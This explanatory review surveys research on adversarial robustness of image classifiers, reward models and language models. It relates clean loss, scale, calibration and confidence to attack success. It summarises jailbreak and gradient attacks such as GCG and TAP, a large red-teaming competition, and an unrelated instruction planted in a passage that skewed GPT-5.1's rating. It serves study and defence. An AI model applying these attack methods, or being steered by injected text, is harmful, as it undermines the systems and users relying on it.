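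Su and colleagues also saw the effect of rescaling. One of their attacks can be set to succeed only if the wrong class's logit exceeds every other logit by a fixed gap. With a gap of 40, it almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, even though this was one of the most vulnerable networks. The low success rate doesn't show robustness, because the range of the logits differs from model to model and a fixed gap is much harder to reach on some networks than on others.

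Ren and colleagues later compared two kinds of test on 63 adversarially trained image classifiers. For each test, they calculated the rank correlation between robustness and ordinary ImageNet accuracy. A rank correlation is 100% when two measures put the models in the same order, 0% when the orders are unrelated, and −100% when one order is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 97.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers often misclassified, and −41.8% under PGD with the 8/255 limit.

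The more accurate models were nearly always better at hard photographs and tended to be worse under a gradient attack. The negative figure doesn't prove that accuracy causes fragility. Adversarial training often lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, and models that had more of it, or trained against larger changes, should have lower accuracy and better results under PGD. A mixture of such models would give a negative correlation even if accuracy itself did no harm. The figure of 97.9% is simpler to explain. Testing on ImageNet-A doesn't involve searching for a weakness in the model under test, so it is a harder accuracy test, even though it is described as adversarial.

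That distinction also settles most of an apparent conflict with a newer result. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They found that attack success falls steadily with the logarithm of model size:

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

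By this formula, a model with 25 million parameters fails on about 42% of the altered images whose originals it classified correctly, and a model with a billion parameters fails on about 21%. Ten times as much training data is associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower. But larger models are usually trained on more data, and when Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points, while the effect of size stayed at 12.5 points.

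None of the six kinds of test behind these figures is an optimised attack:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a first set of geometric masks laid over the picture
- a second set of masks with adjustable shapes and colours
- objects cut out of their photographs and placed on black or patterned backgrounds
- common corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects
- paintings, sketches, embroidery and other artistic versions of the objects

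The procedure doesn't use the model's gradients or outputs to find a change that will fool it. Zimmerli and colleagues call the tests black-box attacks, which is true in that they require no access to the model. They leave gradient-based methods to future work. Their formula is good evidence that larger vision models handle odd-looking pictures better, but it provides no evidence about how those models handle gradient-based attacks such as PGD.

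Letting an attacker choose just one test out of two dozen can more than triple models' failure rates and reverse their order. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four models with the same architecture, all of a type called CLIP that learns by matching images with captions. One had trained on 400 million images and another on 2 billion. Averaged over the six kinds of test, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time on the model with more data and 27.1% on the other. But an attacker would use the most damaging test, which for both models was the most opaque circular mask. It succeeded 87.7% of the time on the model with more data and 83.0% on the other. Even this attacker uses the same mask on every photograph, whereas PGD works out a new change for each one.

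Targeted training could also improve accuracy on masked images as much as a larger model could. On a ten-class version of the task, the densest version of one mask reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a network with 26 million parameters, from 99.9% to 26.2%. People shown the same kind of image stayed above 93%, although only six took part. Zimmerli and colleagues then fine-tuned another copy of ResNet50 on photographs with a fainter mask of the same general design, and its accuracy on the densest mask was 87.2%. DINOv2-B, which is more than three times as large, scored 86.5%, while ViT-B-16, which is about the same size as DINOv2-B, scored only 59.5%. However, copies of ResNet50 fine-tuned in this way coped with new shapes and rotations of the mask but not with new colours.

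(Size does bring steadier gains when image classifiers go through adversarial training, as Bartoldson and colleagues found, but then the models are minimising attack loss and not clean loss.)

### Chat models and capability scores

Language models show the same difference between hard inputs and optimised ones. Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. The score is the weighted combination of the twelve results that varies most from model to model, and it accounted for 71% of the variation in those results. They then compared the score with results from six robustness tests, where higher always means more robust.

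Three of the tests use tricky or altered questions. ANLI consists of questions that people wrote to fool the language models of the time. AdvGLUE takes standard language tasks and adds typos, paraphrases and other changes, many of them optimised against earlier models. AdvGLUE++ also alters standard tasks, but uses stronger attacks on newer models. The other three tests use jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. People wrote one set, a separate language model wrote and refined the TAP set, and a gradient-guided search produced the GCG set.

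| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP jailbreaks | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |

Capability predicts ANLI scores well, so ANLI is now more or less another capability test. The same is nearly true of AdvGLUE. Scores on the unaltered versions of its tasks have a 61.7% correlation with capability, and the adversarial changes did not weaken that correlation. On the jailbreak tests, more capable models did slightly worse, if there was any relation at all.

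A sample of 26 models is small. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of −30% is compatible with a true value from about −62% to +10%, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related. These figures are enough to reject the idea that capability brings strong resistance to jailbreaks, but not to establish that it makes models easier to jailbreak.

Two features of the tests make the negative signs harder to interpret. The jailbreaks were prepared in advance against other models, so the results show how well ready-made attacks transfer, not what an attacker could do by working on each model directly. The tests may also overstate the robustness of weak models, which can fail to produce harmful content because they can't follow a complicated request, a failure that counts as robustness if a test counts only harmful answers.

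A public red-teaming competition in 2025 avoided the first of these problems because people attacked the models directly. They made 1.8 million attempts, across 44 scenarios, against 22 models working as agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. The organisers found only a limited correlation between a model's robustness and its size or capability. The competition was closer to the conditions a deployed system faces than any fixed set of jailbreaks is. But the models came from different developers, who train them against attacks in different ways and to different degrees, so differences in safety training could hide a real benefit of capability.

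### The same model at different sizes

A cleaner comparison takes one family of models and varies only the size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* with Pythia, a set of ten language models with the same basic design and training data. In their experiments, the Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5, a more capable family, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

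Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers by replacing the last layer and training them on 20,000 examples of each of six tasks. Two were ordinary text classification tasks, in which the model judged whether an email is spam or whether an IMDB film review is positive. In another two, the model chose the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot replies. The last two were simple puzzles, in which the model checked whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch) or whether the first of two words is longer (WordLength).

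Each attack added a short run of tokens to the input. One chose the tokens at random, GCG used gradients, and BEAST searched without gradients. Here GCG works much like PGD on images, changing the input to lower the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and the wrong label. Howe and colleagues attacked only inputs that the model had classified correctly, so higher accuracy alone didn't improve a model's robustness figure.

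Three of the Pythia results under GCG show how much the results differ between tasks. The accuracies are the lowest Howe and colleagues recorded on ordinary inputs for the smallest and largest models.

| Task | Accuracy, smallest model | Accuracy, largest model | Attack success as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 86.1% | 95.5% | falls from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
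| WordLength | 87.6% | 96.0% | no clear change |

The contrast between IMDB and WordLength is the most telling. Accuracy rose by eight or nine points on both tasks, which suggests that clean loss fell on both, although the study doesn't plot it. On IMDB the larger models were also far harder to attack, and on WordLength they weren't. So a gain in ordinary performance can come with a great deal of robustness or none, and the size of the gain doesn't reveal which. On Spam, a model more than fifty times larger was easier to attack. (Only the trends are comparable across tasks, since Howe and colleagues adjusted the strength of the attack to each one.)

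Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Larger versions were somewhat more robust on IMDB and the harmlessness task, but not on Spam and not obviously on the helpfulness task. Robustness also differed less between sizes than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it text written by larger models, also contributed.

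Size helped consistently in only one Qwen2.5 experiment, which tested whether chat versions of the models would refuse harmful requests. Each larger version was harder to attack successfully. Unlike the models that classified text, the chat versions had gone through safety training. Howe and colleagues think that larger models learn more from each example of such training, so both size and safety training would have contributed to the improvement. Their experiments with adversarial training support this explanation, though they didn't test chat models of the same sizes without safety training.

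### How much effort an attack takes

Howe and colleagues also varied how long the attacks ran, because a success rate at one attack strength can leave out a lot. Success rose smoothly with the computing power spent and did not level off. Larger Pythia models took more search steps to break than smaller ones, but Qwen2.5 models took about the same number at every size.

Larger models always take more total computation to attack, because each step of the search has to run the model. That hinders an attacker with limited computation, but the defender also used more computation to train the larger model. Howe and colleagues therefore divided the computation used in each attack by the computation used to train the model. By this measure, larger models were still harder to break in most, but not all, combinations of model family, task and attack. This is the best evidence in the study that size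 itself brings some protection, although a patient attacker can still get the same result by using more computation.

Adversarial training had a much larger effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought attack success below 5% for models of every size. Performance on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so clean accuracy would not have revealed how much robustness had changed.

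Adversarial training took little compute compared with the original training. On Spam, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training compute had succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute because each round used more. Large models that began with an advantage kept it but did not widen it, as small models improved in proportion.

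Howe and colleagues worked out how much computing power an attacker needed for a 2% success rate on Spam as the defender used more for adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the attacker had the advantage, because when the defender doubled its computing power, the attacker could restore the success rate by less than doubling its own. The balance moved towards the defender as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computing power than defending it, but this is an extrapolation, since no model in the study was that large.

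The training also protected models only against attacks similar to those they had seen. Models trained against GCG resisted BEAST, which is weaker. When Howe and colleagues moved the added tokens from the end of the input to nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost more of it. When the tokens came at the very beginning, no size of model was reliably robust. Larger models did have an advantage, since they generalised better from the attacks in their training to slightly different ones, but they didn't generalise very far.

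### Clean loss next to attack success

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) lists each model's clean cross-entropy loss beside its attack success rates, whereas the other studies use a substitute for the loss. It covers three kinds of model that score texts. A retriever finds passages relevant to a search query, a reranker puts a shortlist of passages in order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers. An attack edits a bad text to make it score higher than a good one.

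Tamber and colleagues trained versions of each model with different defences, at different strengths. All versions of a model started from the same network and had their losses measured on the same data, so size, vocabulary and task can't explain the differences between them. The table compares three versions of each model. The attack makes up to 512 simple edits to characters and words and keeps those that raise the score most.

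| Kind of model | Version | Clean loss | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | no defence | 0.879 | 99.7% |
| Retriever | lowest clean loss | 0.860 | 98.6% |
| Retriever | strongest training on simple edits | 0.881 | 78.0% |
| Reranker | no defence | 0.660 | 94.2% |
| Reranker | lowest clean loss | 0.630 | 91.1% |
| Reranker | strongest training on simple edits | 0.654 | 30.2% |
| Reward model | no defence | 0.184 | 93.3% |
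| Reward model | lowest clean loss | 0.171 | 92.7% |
| Reward model | strongest training on simple edits | 0.182 | 29.7% |

In all three cases, the version with the lowest clean loss was only slightly more robust than the version with no defence. The version trained most heavily on simple edits had a higher clean loss but was much more robust. Choosing a reward model by clean loss would mean choosing one that fails 92.7% of the time over one that fails 29.7% of the time.

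The figures that Tamber and colleagues give for all 17 versions of the reward model support the same conclusion. The rank correlation calculated from them between clean loss and attack success under simple edits is about −0.4, so versions with a lower loss were, if anything, easier to attack. This is weak evidence, because all the losses lie between 0.171 and 0.184 and the study's design partly produces the pattern. Tamber and colleagues chose the medium strength of each defence to minimise loss, then picked a stronger setting that had to have a higher loss. Stronger training also tends to give more robustness, so some of the most robust versions were bound to have a higher loss than their medium-strength counterparts.

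Loss and attack success can also fall together. Medium-strength training on simple edits lowered the reward model's clean loss from 0.184 to 0.174 and the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 67.0%. Most of the defences improved both robustness and ordinary performance. But training the model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text produced an even lower loss, 0.171, and barely improved robustness. How much robustness improved when clean loss fell depended on the training method.

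The robust version in the table was trained on the kind of edit that the attack in the table uses, and it is not robust in general. When Tamber and colleagues instead replaced words with plausible alternatives suggested by a language model, the attack succeeded 95.0% of the time, though it needed 106 edits on average, compared with 49 for the undefended reward model.

Tamber and colleagues also tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong family of reward models that, as far as they know, had no adversarial training.

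| Parameters | Simple edits | Gradient-guided edits | Plausible word swaps | Inserted unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

These are attack success rates, so lower is better. The middle-sized model was the most robust against all three kinds of edit, and the largest was about as vulnerable as the smallest. Inserting an irrelevant sentence into a good answer raised its score more often as the models grew. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a larger reward model isn't necessarily more robust.

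The inserted sentences also had some effect on a much larger system. Tamber and colleagues put an unrelated, violent instruction at the top of a medical passage and asked GPT-5.1, a frontier model from late 2025, to rate how relevant the passage was to a search query. GPT-5.1 gave it the highest possible rating, though it didn't follow the instruction. This is one example chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. None of these comparisons covers the frontier models of 2026, which may show a different pattern.

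Clean loss can also be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is when nobody is attacking it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot learns to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. If some bad answers score highly, training pushes the chatbot towards them, much as an attacker would search for them. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with two reward models of 8 billion parameters. One had no defence and a clean loss of 0.157, while the other had strong training against several attacks and a clean loss of 0.158.

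A separate language model then compared the chatbots' answers. It rated the answers from the chatbot trained with the robust reward model higher in 46.5% of comparisons and the other chatbot's answers higher in 42.5%, with the rest tied. Under a stricter limit on how far training could move the chatbot from its starting point, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. Both differences are modest but statistically significant. The chatbots trained with the robust reward model also tended to move less from their starting points.

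## What does a model's confidence say about its robustness?

Confidence on its own is a poor guide to robustness. It can rise or fall without any change in the decision boundary, and attackers can often make a model give wrong answers with as much confidence as correct ones. Confidence is more useful when the model has been trained to resist attacks, but even then an attacker who aims for confident errors finds many.

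### How confidence enters the loss

Once a model classifies an example correctly, training can lower the loss further just by raising the model's confidence, as in the rescaling examples. When the model is wrong, higher confidence raises the minimum possible loss, because the correct class can have at most the remaining probability. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999 has a loss of at least 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 nats, respectively.

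If a two-class model is right on 95% of new inputs and equally confident on all of them, its average loss is 0.20 nats at a confidence of 0.95, 0.24 at 0.99 and 0.35 at 0.999. The loss on new inputs is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. But once the model gets its whole training set right, the training loss keeps falling as confidence rises, so training can push confidence beyond what the accuracy on new inputs justifies. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks are often overconfident.

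### Confidence, calibration and distance

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts predictions into buckets by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₖ (share of predictions in bucket k) · |accuracy in bucket k − average confidence in bucket k|

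Suppose 80% of a model's predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 95% of the time, and the other 20% have a confidence of 0.85 but are right only 75% of the time. The ECE is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

Distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change to an input that changes the model's answer. The table below again uses the constructed task with one fairly reliable feature, A, and 900 weak ones, where the attacker may shift every feature by up to 0.2. Two rows use rescaled logits, which do not change any answers.

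| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE (points) | Typical distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 95% | 95% | 0 | 1 |
| Feature A, logits × 5 | 95% | almost 100% | 5 | 1 |
| 900 weak features | 99.87% | 99.87% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 900 weak features, logits ÷ 5 | 99.87% | 95% | 5 | 0.1 |

The models in the top and bottom rows have the same average confidence, but fooling the top one takes a change ten times as large. Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee robustness either, because it only means that confidence matches accuracy on ordinary inputs. When the attacker shifts the weak features, the perfectly calibrated model that relies on them keeps its average confidence of 99.87%, while its accuracy falls to 0.13%.

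Real networks can also become better calibrated without becoming more robust. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on held-out data. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, report that it cut a CIFAR-10 network's ECE from 2.5 to 0.8 points. Because this method only rescales the logits, every input stayed as far from the boundary as before.

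### Confident mistakes

Goodfellow and colleagues were among the first to report that networks often misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. This is partly because an attack like PGD is designed to maximize the loss, so it keeps pushing the probability of the correct class towards zero even after the answer changes. With two classes, this pushes confidence in the wrong answer towards 100%, whereas an attack that stopped at the decision boundary would find errors with confidence near 50%.

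Networks can also assign high confidence to inputs that resemble nothing in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) explained this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. An input moved far enough in a fixed direction eventually stays in one region. From there each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others keeps growing. Unless two or more logits tie for fastest, the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%.

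Pixel values are bounded, so this argument doesn't directly cover valid images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) tested valid images in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. They generated random noise images and adjusted each pixel slightly to raise the network's confidence. They set a confidence threshold that 99% of correctly classified photographs would pass. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 83.3% of the noise images also passed. Standard adversarial training, in which half of the images in each batch were attacked, only reduced this to 75.0%.

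### Are easily attacked inputs badly calibrated?

Confidence and robustness are related in some measurable ways. Qin and colleagues reasoned that a network should be less confident about inputs close to its decision boundary, but that overconfident networks might not be. They tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. For each test image, they used an optimised attack to find the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that altered the network's answer. They sorted the images by that distance into ten equal groups and measured accuracy, confidence and ECE in each.

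Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance from the boundary, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest among the images easiest to attack and close to zero among the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception, since its most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that more training data and less overfitting may explain this.

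Some of the pattern follows from the accuracy figures. If a network gets nearly every answer in a group right, it can't be very overconfident on that group, because confidence can't exceed 100%. The comparison is also between inputs to the same network, so it doesn't imply that a better-calibrated network is harder to attack.

Qin and colleagues used the finding to improve calibration. Their method softens the training labels, which sets the target below full confidence, by a different amount for each of the ten groups. After each pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy on held-out images from each group and softens that group's labels further if confidence is too high. The ECE fell from 2.5 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and from 6.1 to 2.3 on CIFAR-100. In a separate test with a smaller network, on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the ECE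 fell from 16.7 to 6.4.

These tests measure calibration on ordinary and damaged images, not attacked ones. The method uses an attack to decide which labels to soften, but a lower ECE on these images is no evidence that the network would resist an attack on its answers or confidence.

### Adversarially trained models

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. They defined overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, even on ordinary images. They were not always better calibrated, though, because a network can also have too little confidence in its correct answers.

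The pairs differ in more than adversarial training. Some of the robust networks had extra training data that their counterparts lacked, and the robust networks tended to be less accurate on ordinary images. One scored 89.7%, for example, against 95.1% for its counterpart. A less accurate model should be less confident, so lower average confidence alone would be weak evidence of better calibration.

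A more useful test is whether confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. For two CIFAR-10 architectures, the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Squares attack randomly alters the image, without using gradients, until the model's answer changes.

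| Network | Training | Ordinary images | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18 | adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Under PGD, the ordinary networks were usually more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, though they got few PGD images right, so this comparison depends on a small number of correct answers. The adversarially trained networks showed the opposite pattern, and a confidence threshold would have caught many of their errors.

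Confidence was far more useful against Squares, even on the ordinary networks. Grabinski and colleagues interpret this contrast as a sign that adversarial training overfits to gradient attacks like those used in training. The stopping rule probably matters too, because an attack that ends as soon as the predicted class changes leaves the image near the decision boundary, where confidence is low. Neither attack is designed to raise confidence in the wrong answer, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the attacker knew about the threshold.

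### Rejecting low-confidence inputs

Stutz and colleagues designed a defence for that attacker. Standard adversarial training asks for full confidence in the correct label on every attacked image. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training or CCAT, asks for less confidence as the change to the image grows. If δ is the change, ε the most that any pixel may change and K the number of classes, the target for each attacked image is

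target = λ · (all probability on the correct class) + (1 − λ) · (1/K on every class)

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰

An unaltered image keeps its normal label. When the change uses a tenth of the allowance, λ is 0.35, and when it uses half, λ is 0.001, so the network should give all classes nearly equal probability. Half of each training batch is ordinary images, which train the network to be confident near real data. In use, the system rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold. The hope is that the network will also have low confidence on kinds of change absent from training.

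CCAT also avoids a conflict that standard adversarial training can create. Suppose the data contain only two points, exactly ε apart, with different labels. An attacker can turn either point into the other, so standard adversarial training trains the network to predict both labels with full confidence at both points. The best the network can do is predict the more common label everywhere and always get the other point wrong. CCAT's target for a point changed by the full ε is the uniform distribution, which doesn't favour either label, so the network can classify both unaltered points correctly.

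To test CCAT fairly, Stutz and colleagues changed the attack's goal from lowering the correct class's probability to raising the confidence of a wrong class. For each kind of change, they ran several attacks, with up to 50 random restarts, and kept the most confident error found for each image. They set the threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified ordinary images and let the other networks reject inputs in the same way. The table shows error rates among inputs that passed the threshold, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Both methods trained only on the kind of change in the top row.

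| Permitted change | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| Euclidean length up to 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| Sum of all changes up to 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 78.7% | 66.1% | 33.6% | 3.7% |

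The threshold gave ordinarily trained networks almost no protection. Under the 0.03 limit, their error rate was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on SVHN. CCAT did much better against most kinds of change it had not been trained on, and none of the adjusted noise images passed its threshold. But on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than standard adversarial training against the change both had trained on, and both failed more than 90% of the time against changes twice as large. An attacker who targets confidence therefore weakens this defence a great deal but does not make it useless.

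The search also had to be more thorough. On SVHN, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6% on CCAT, but combining all the attacks and restarts raised it to 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. A tester who ran only one attack would have overstated CCAT's advantage, and a stronger search might reduce it further.

These figures don't count a rejected input as a failure, which makes sense if a person can check the rejected cases. But an attacker who only wants the system to reject legitimate inputs has an easier task. Although CCAT is harder to fool into confident mistakes, it wasn't better calibrated on ordinary images. When Qin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, its ECE was 8.0 points, compared with 6.1 for ordinary training.

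### Lowering confidence on purpose

If attacked networks are too confident, an obvious remedy is to train them to be less confident. Label smoothing takes a fraction α, the smoothing strength, of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it equally over all N classes. The correct class then has a target of 1 − α + α/N, and every other class has α/N. Logit squeezing does not change the labels but adds a penalty for large logits to the training loss.

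Both methods raise the lowest training loss that a model can reach. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the correct class's target is 0.82 and each of the others is 0.02. A model that matches these targets exactly has the lowest possible training loss, 0.87 nats. With α = 0.95, the targets are 0.145 and 0.095, and the minimum is 2.29 nats, barely below the 2.30 nats of a model that assigns every class equal probability. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.95, and it still classified 90.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

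Shafahi and colleagues wanted the benefits of adversarial training without the cost of running attacks during training. Their starting point was an estimate of the smallest change per pixel that switches the answer from the correct class y to another class k:

ε ≈ (z(y) − z(k)) / ‖∇z(y) − ∇z(k)‖₁

This is the earlier ratio m/L, margin over rate of change, except that it uses the slope at the image itself instead of a proven limit on the slope. Adversarial training shrank both the margin and the slope, but shrank the slope much more, so the distance grew. Shafahi and colleagues asked whether shrinking the logits directly would have the same effect.

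Label smoothing didn't work by itself. On handwritten digits with smoothing of 0.2, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 0%, because smoothing reduced the gap between the logits as much as it reduced the gap's rate of change. Training on images with random noise, but without smoothing, gave about 12% accuracy. Combining smoothing and noise gave 76.8%, still below the 93.2% from adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues argue that noise extends the effect of smoothing beyond the training images to the space around them, where an attacker searches.

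On CIFAR-10, a network with logit squeezing and noise classified 52.3% of images correctly under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. When Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack on their network for 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 40.9%. They acknowledge that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network under such strong attacks.

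Changing the attack's objective can matter as much as running it for longer. With label smoothing of 0.95 and the same number of PGD steps, accuracy was 53.9% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 40.7% when it targeted the logit margin. This fits Robey and colleagues' objection to cross-entropy attacks. When a model is almost undecided between ten classes, such an attack raises the scores of all nine wrong classes about equally, although only one needs to overtake the correct class. This is probably not the whole explanation, because with smoothing of 0.8 and longer training the two objectives gave nearly the same accuracy, 43.5% and 43.0%.

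Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) found in *Guidance Through Surrogate* that label smoothing produced most of the apparent robustness in one setting. They argue that smoothed labels flatten the loss close to the training images, which weakens the gradients that an attack follows but leaves adversarial inputs nearby. To show this, they trained networks on images altered by a large random step and then a single FGSM step. Accuracy under PGD was 0% without smoothing and about 75% when smoothing lowered the correct class's target to 0.25.

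Their stronger attack uses directions from a second network that doesn't have this flat loss. It looks for changes that make the target network's logits resemble those of the second network on the attacked image and differ from its own logits on the original. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained with label smoothing under attacks limited to 8/255. Feature Scattering is a published defence that builds its training attacks differently.

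| Training method | Data | 100 steps of PGD | Guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks | CIFAR-10 | 72.9% | 29.7% |
| One-step attacks | CIFAR-100 | 39.5% | 1.6% |
| Feature Scattering | CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 40.9% |
| Feature Scattering | CIFAR-100 | 42.0% | 1.1% |
| Multi-step PGD | CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 44.7% |
| Multi-step PGD | CIFAR-100 | 25.6% | 23.4% |

The multi-step networks look the least robust under ordinary PGD on both datasets, but they are the most robust under the guided attack. Smoothing made little difference to them. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy under the guided attack was 44.0% without smoothing and 44.7% with it. The problem was therefore combining smoothing with weak attacks during training. Feature Scattering has other unusual ingredients, so its losses in accuracy can't all be attributed to smoothing, but the experiment with one-step attacks varied only the smoothing.

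### Extreme confidence and failed attacks

Very high confidence can also make a model look robust. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the logits of a language model after it had been trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked it by replacing words or altering characters.

| Version of the same model | Average confidence | Ordinary accuracy | Under a word-swap attack | Under a character attack |
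|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 89.0% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Logits scaled up | 99.98% | 89.0% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Logits scaled down | 50.00007% | 89.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |

For every possible review, all three versions predict the same label, so they are equally robust. The attacks choose their edits based on how the model's probabilities change, which gives them little information when every confidence is nearly identical. The version with scaled-down logits has a clean loss of 0.69 nats, the same as assigning 50% to each label, although it is right 89% of the time.

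An attacker who can see the logits can rescale them before the search. Raina and colleagues found that this removes most of the apparent gain in robustness. They also found that such a gain can arise by accident. Normalising the gradients during otherwise ordinary training raised average confidence to 99.96%, and accuracy under the word-swap attack rose from 20.4% to 53.0%.

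## Is the loss on attacked inputs a reliable measure of robustness?

A very low worst-case loss guarantees that a model is robust. Above a few tenths of a nat, the guarantee weakens quickly, and models with the same loss can have very different robust accuracies. A loss measured with one attack guarantees nothing about other attacks, but that loss can still be useful for comparing models that share a design and a training method.

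### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

Since any misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the worst-case loss caps the share of inputs that an attacker can break:

robust error rate ≤ worst-case loss / 0.693

where the robust error rate is 1 minus the robust accuracy. A worst-case loss of 0.2 nats caps it at 29%, and a loss of 0.02 nats caps it at 2.9%. At 0.693 nats the cap reaches 100% and excludes nothing. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, derives the same constant for two-class problems that some classifier could solve without errors, with a proof that carries over directly to attacked inputs.

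A model can have a high worst-case loss and still make few errors. A few extremely confident mistakes can cause this. If the attacker can push the correct class's probability down to one in a billion on 1% of inputs, each of those inputs has a loss of 20.7 nats, and together they add 0.21 nats to the average loss. A worst-case loss of about 0.2 nats is therefore compatible with a robust error rate of 1% and also with one of 29%.

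The other cause is probability spread almost evenly over many classes. With ten classes, the model predicts the correct one if its probability is slightly more than 0.1 and the others are slightly less, and the loss is then just under ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A model that gave such probabilities on every attacked input would have a robust accuracy of 100%. For a single input, the loss shows whether the answer is right only if it falls outside a certain range, which widens with the number of classes.

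| Number of classes | Certainly right if the loss is below | Certainly wrong if the loss is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 6.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.69 | 11.51 |

The last row is roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary.

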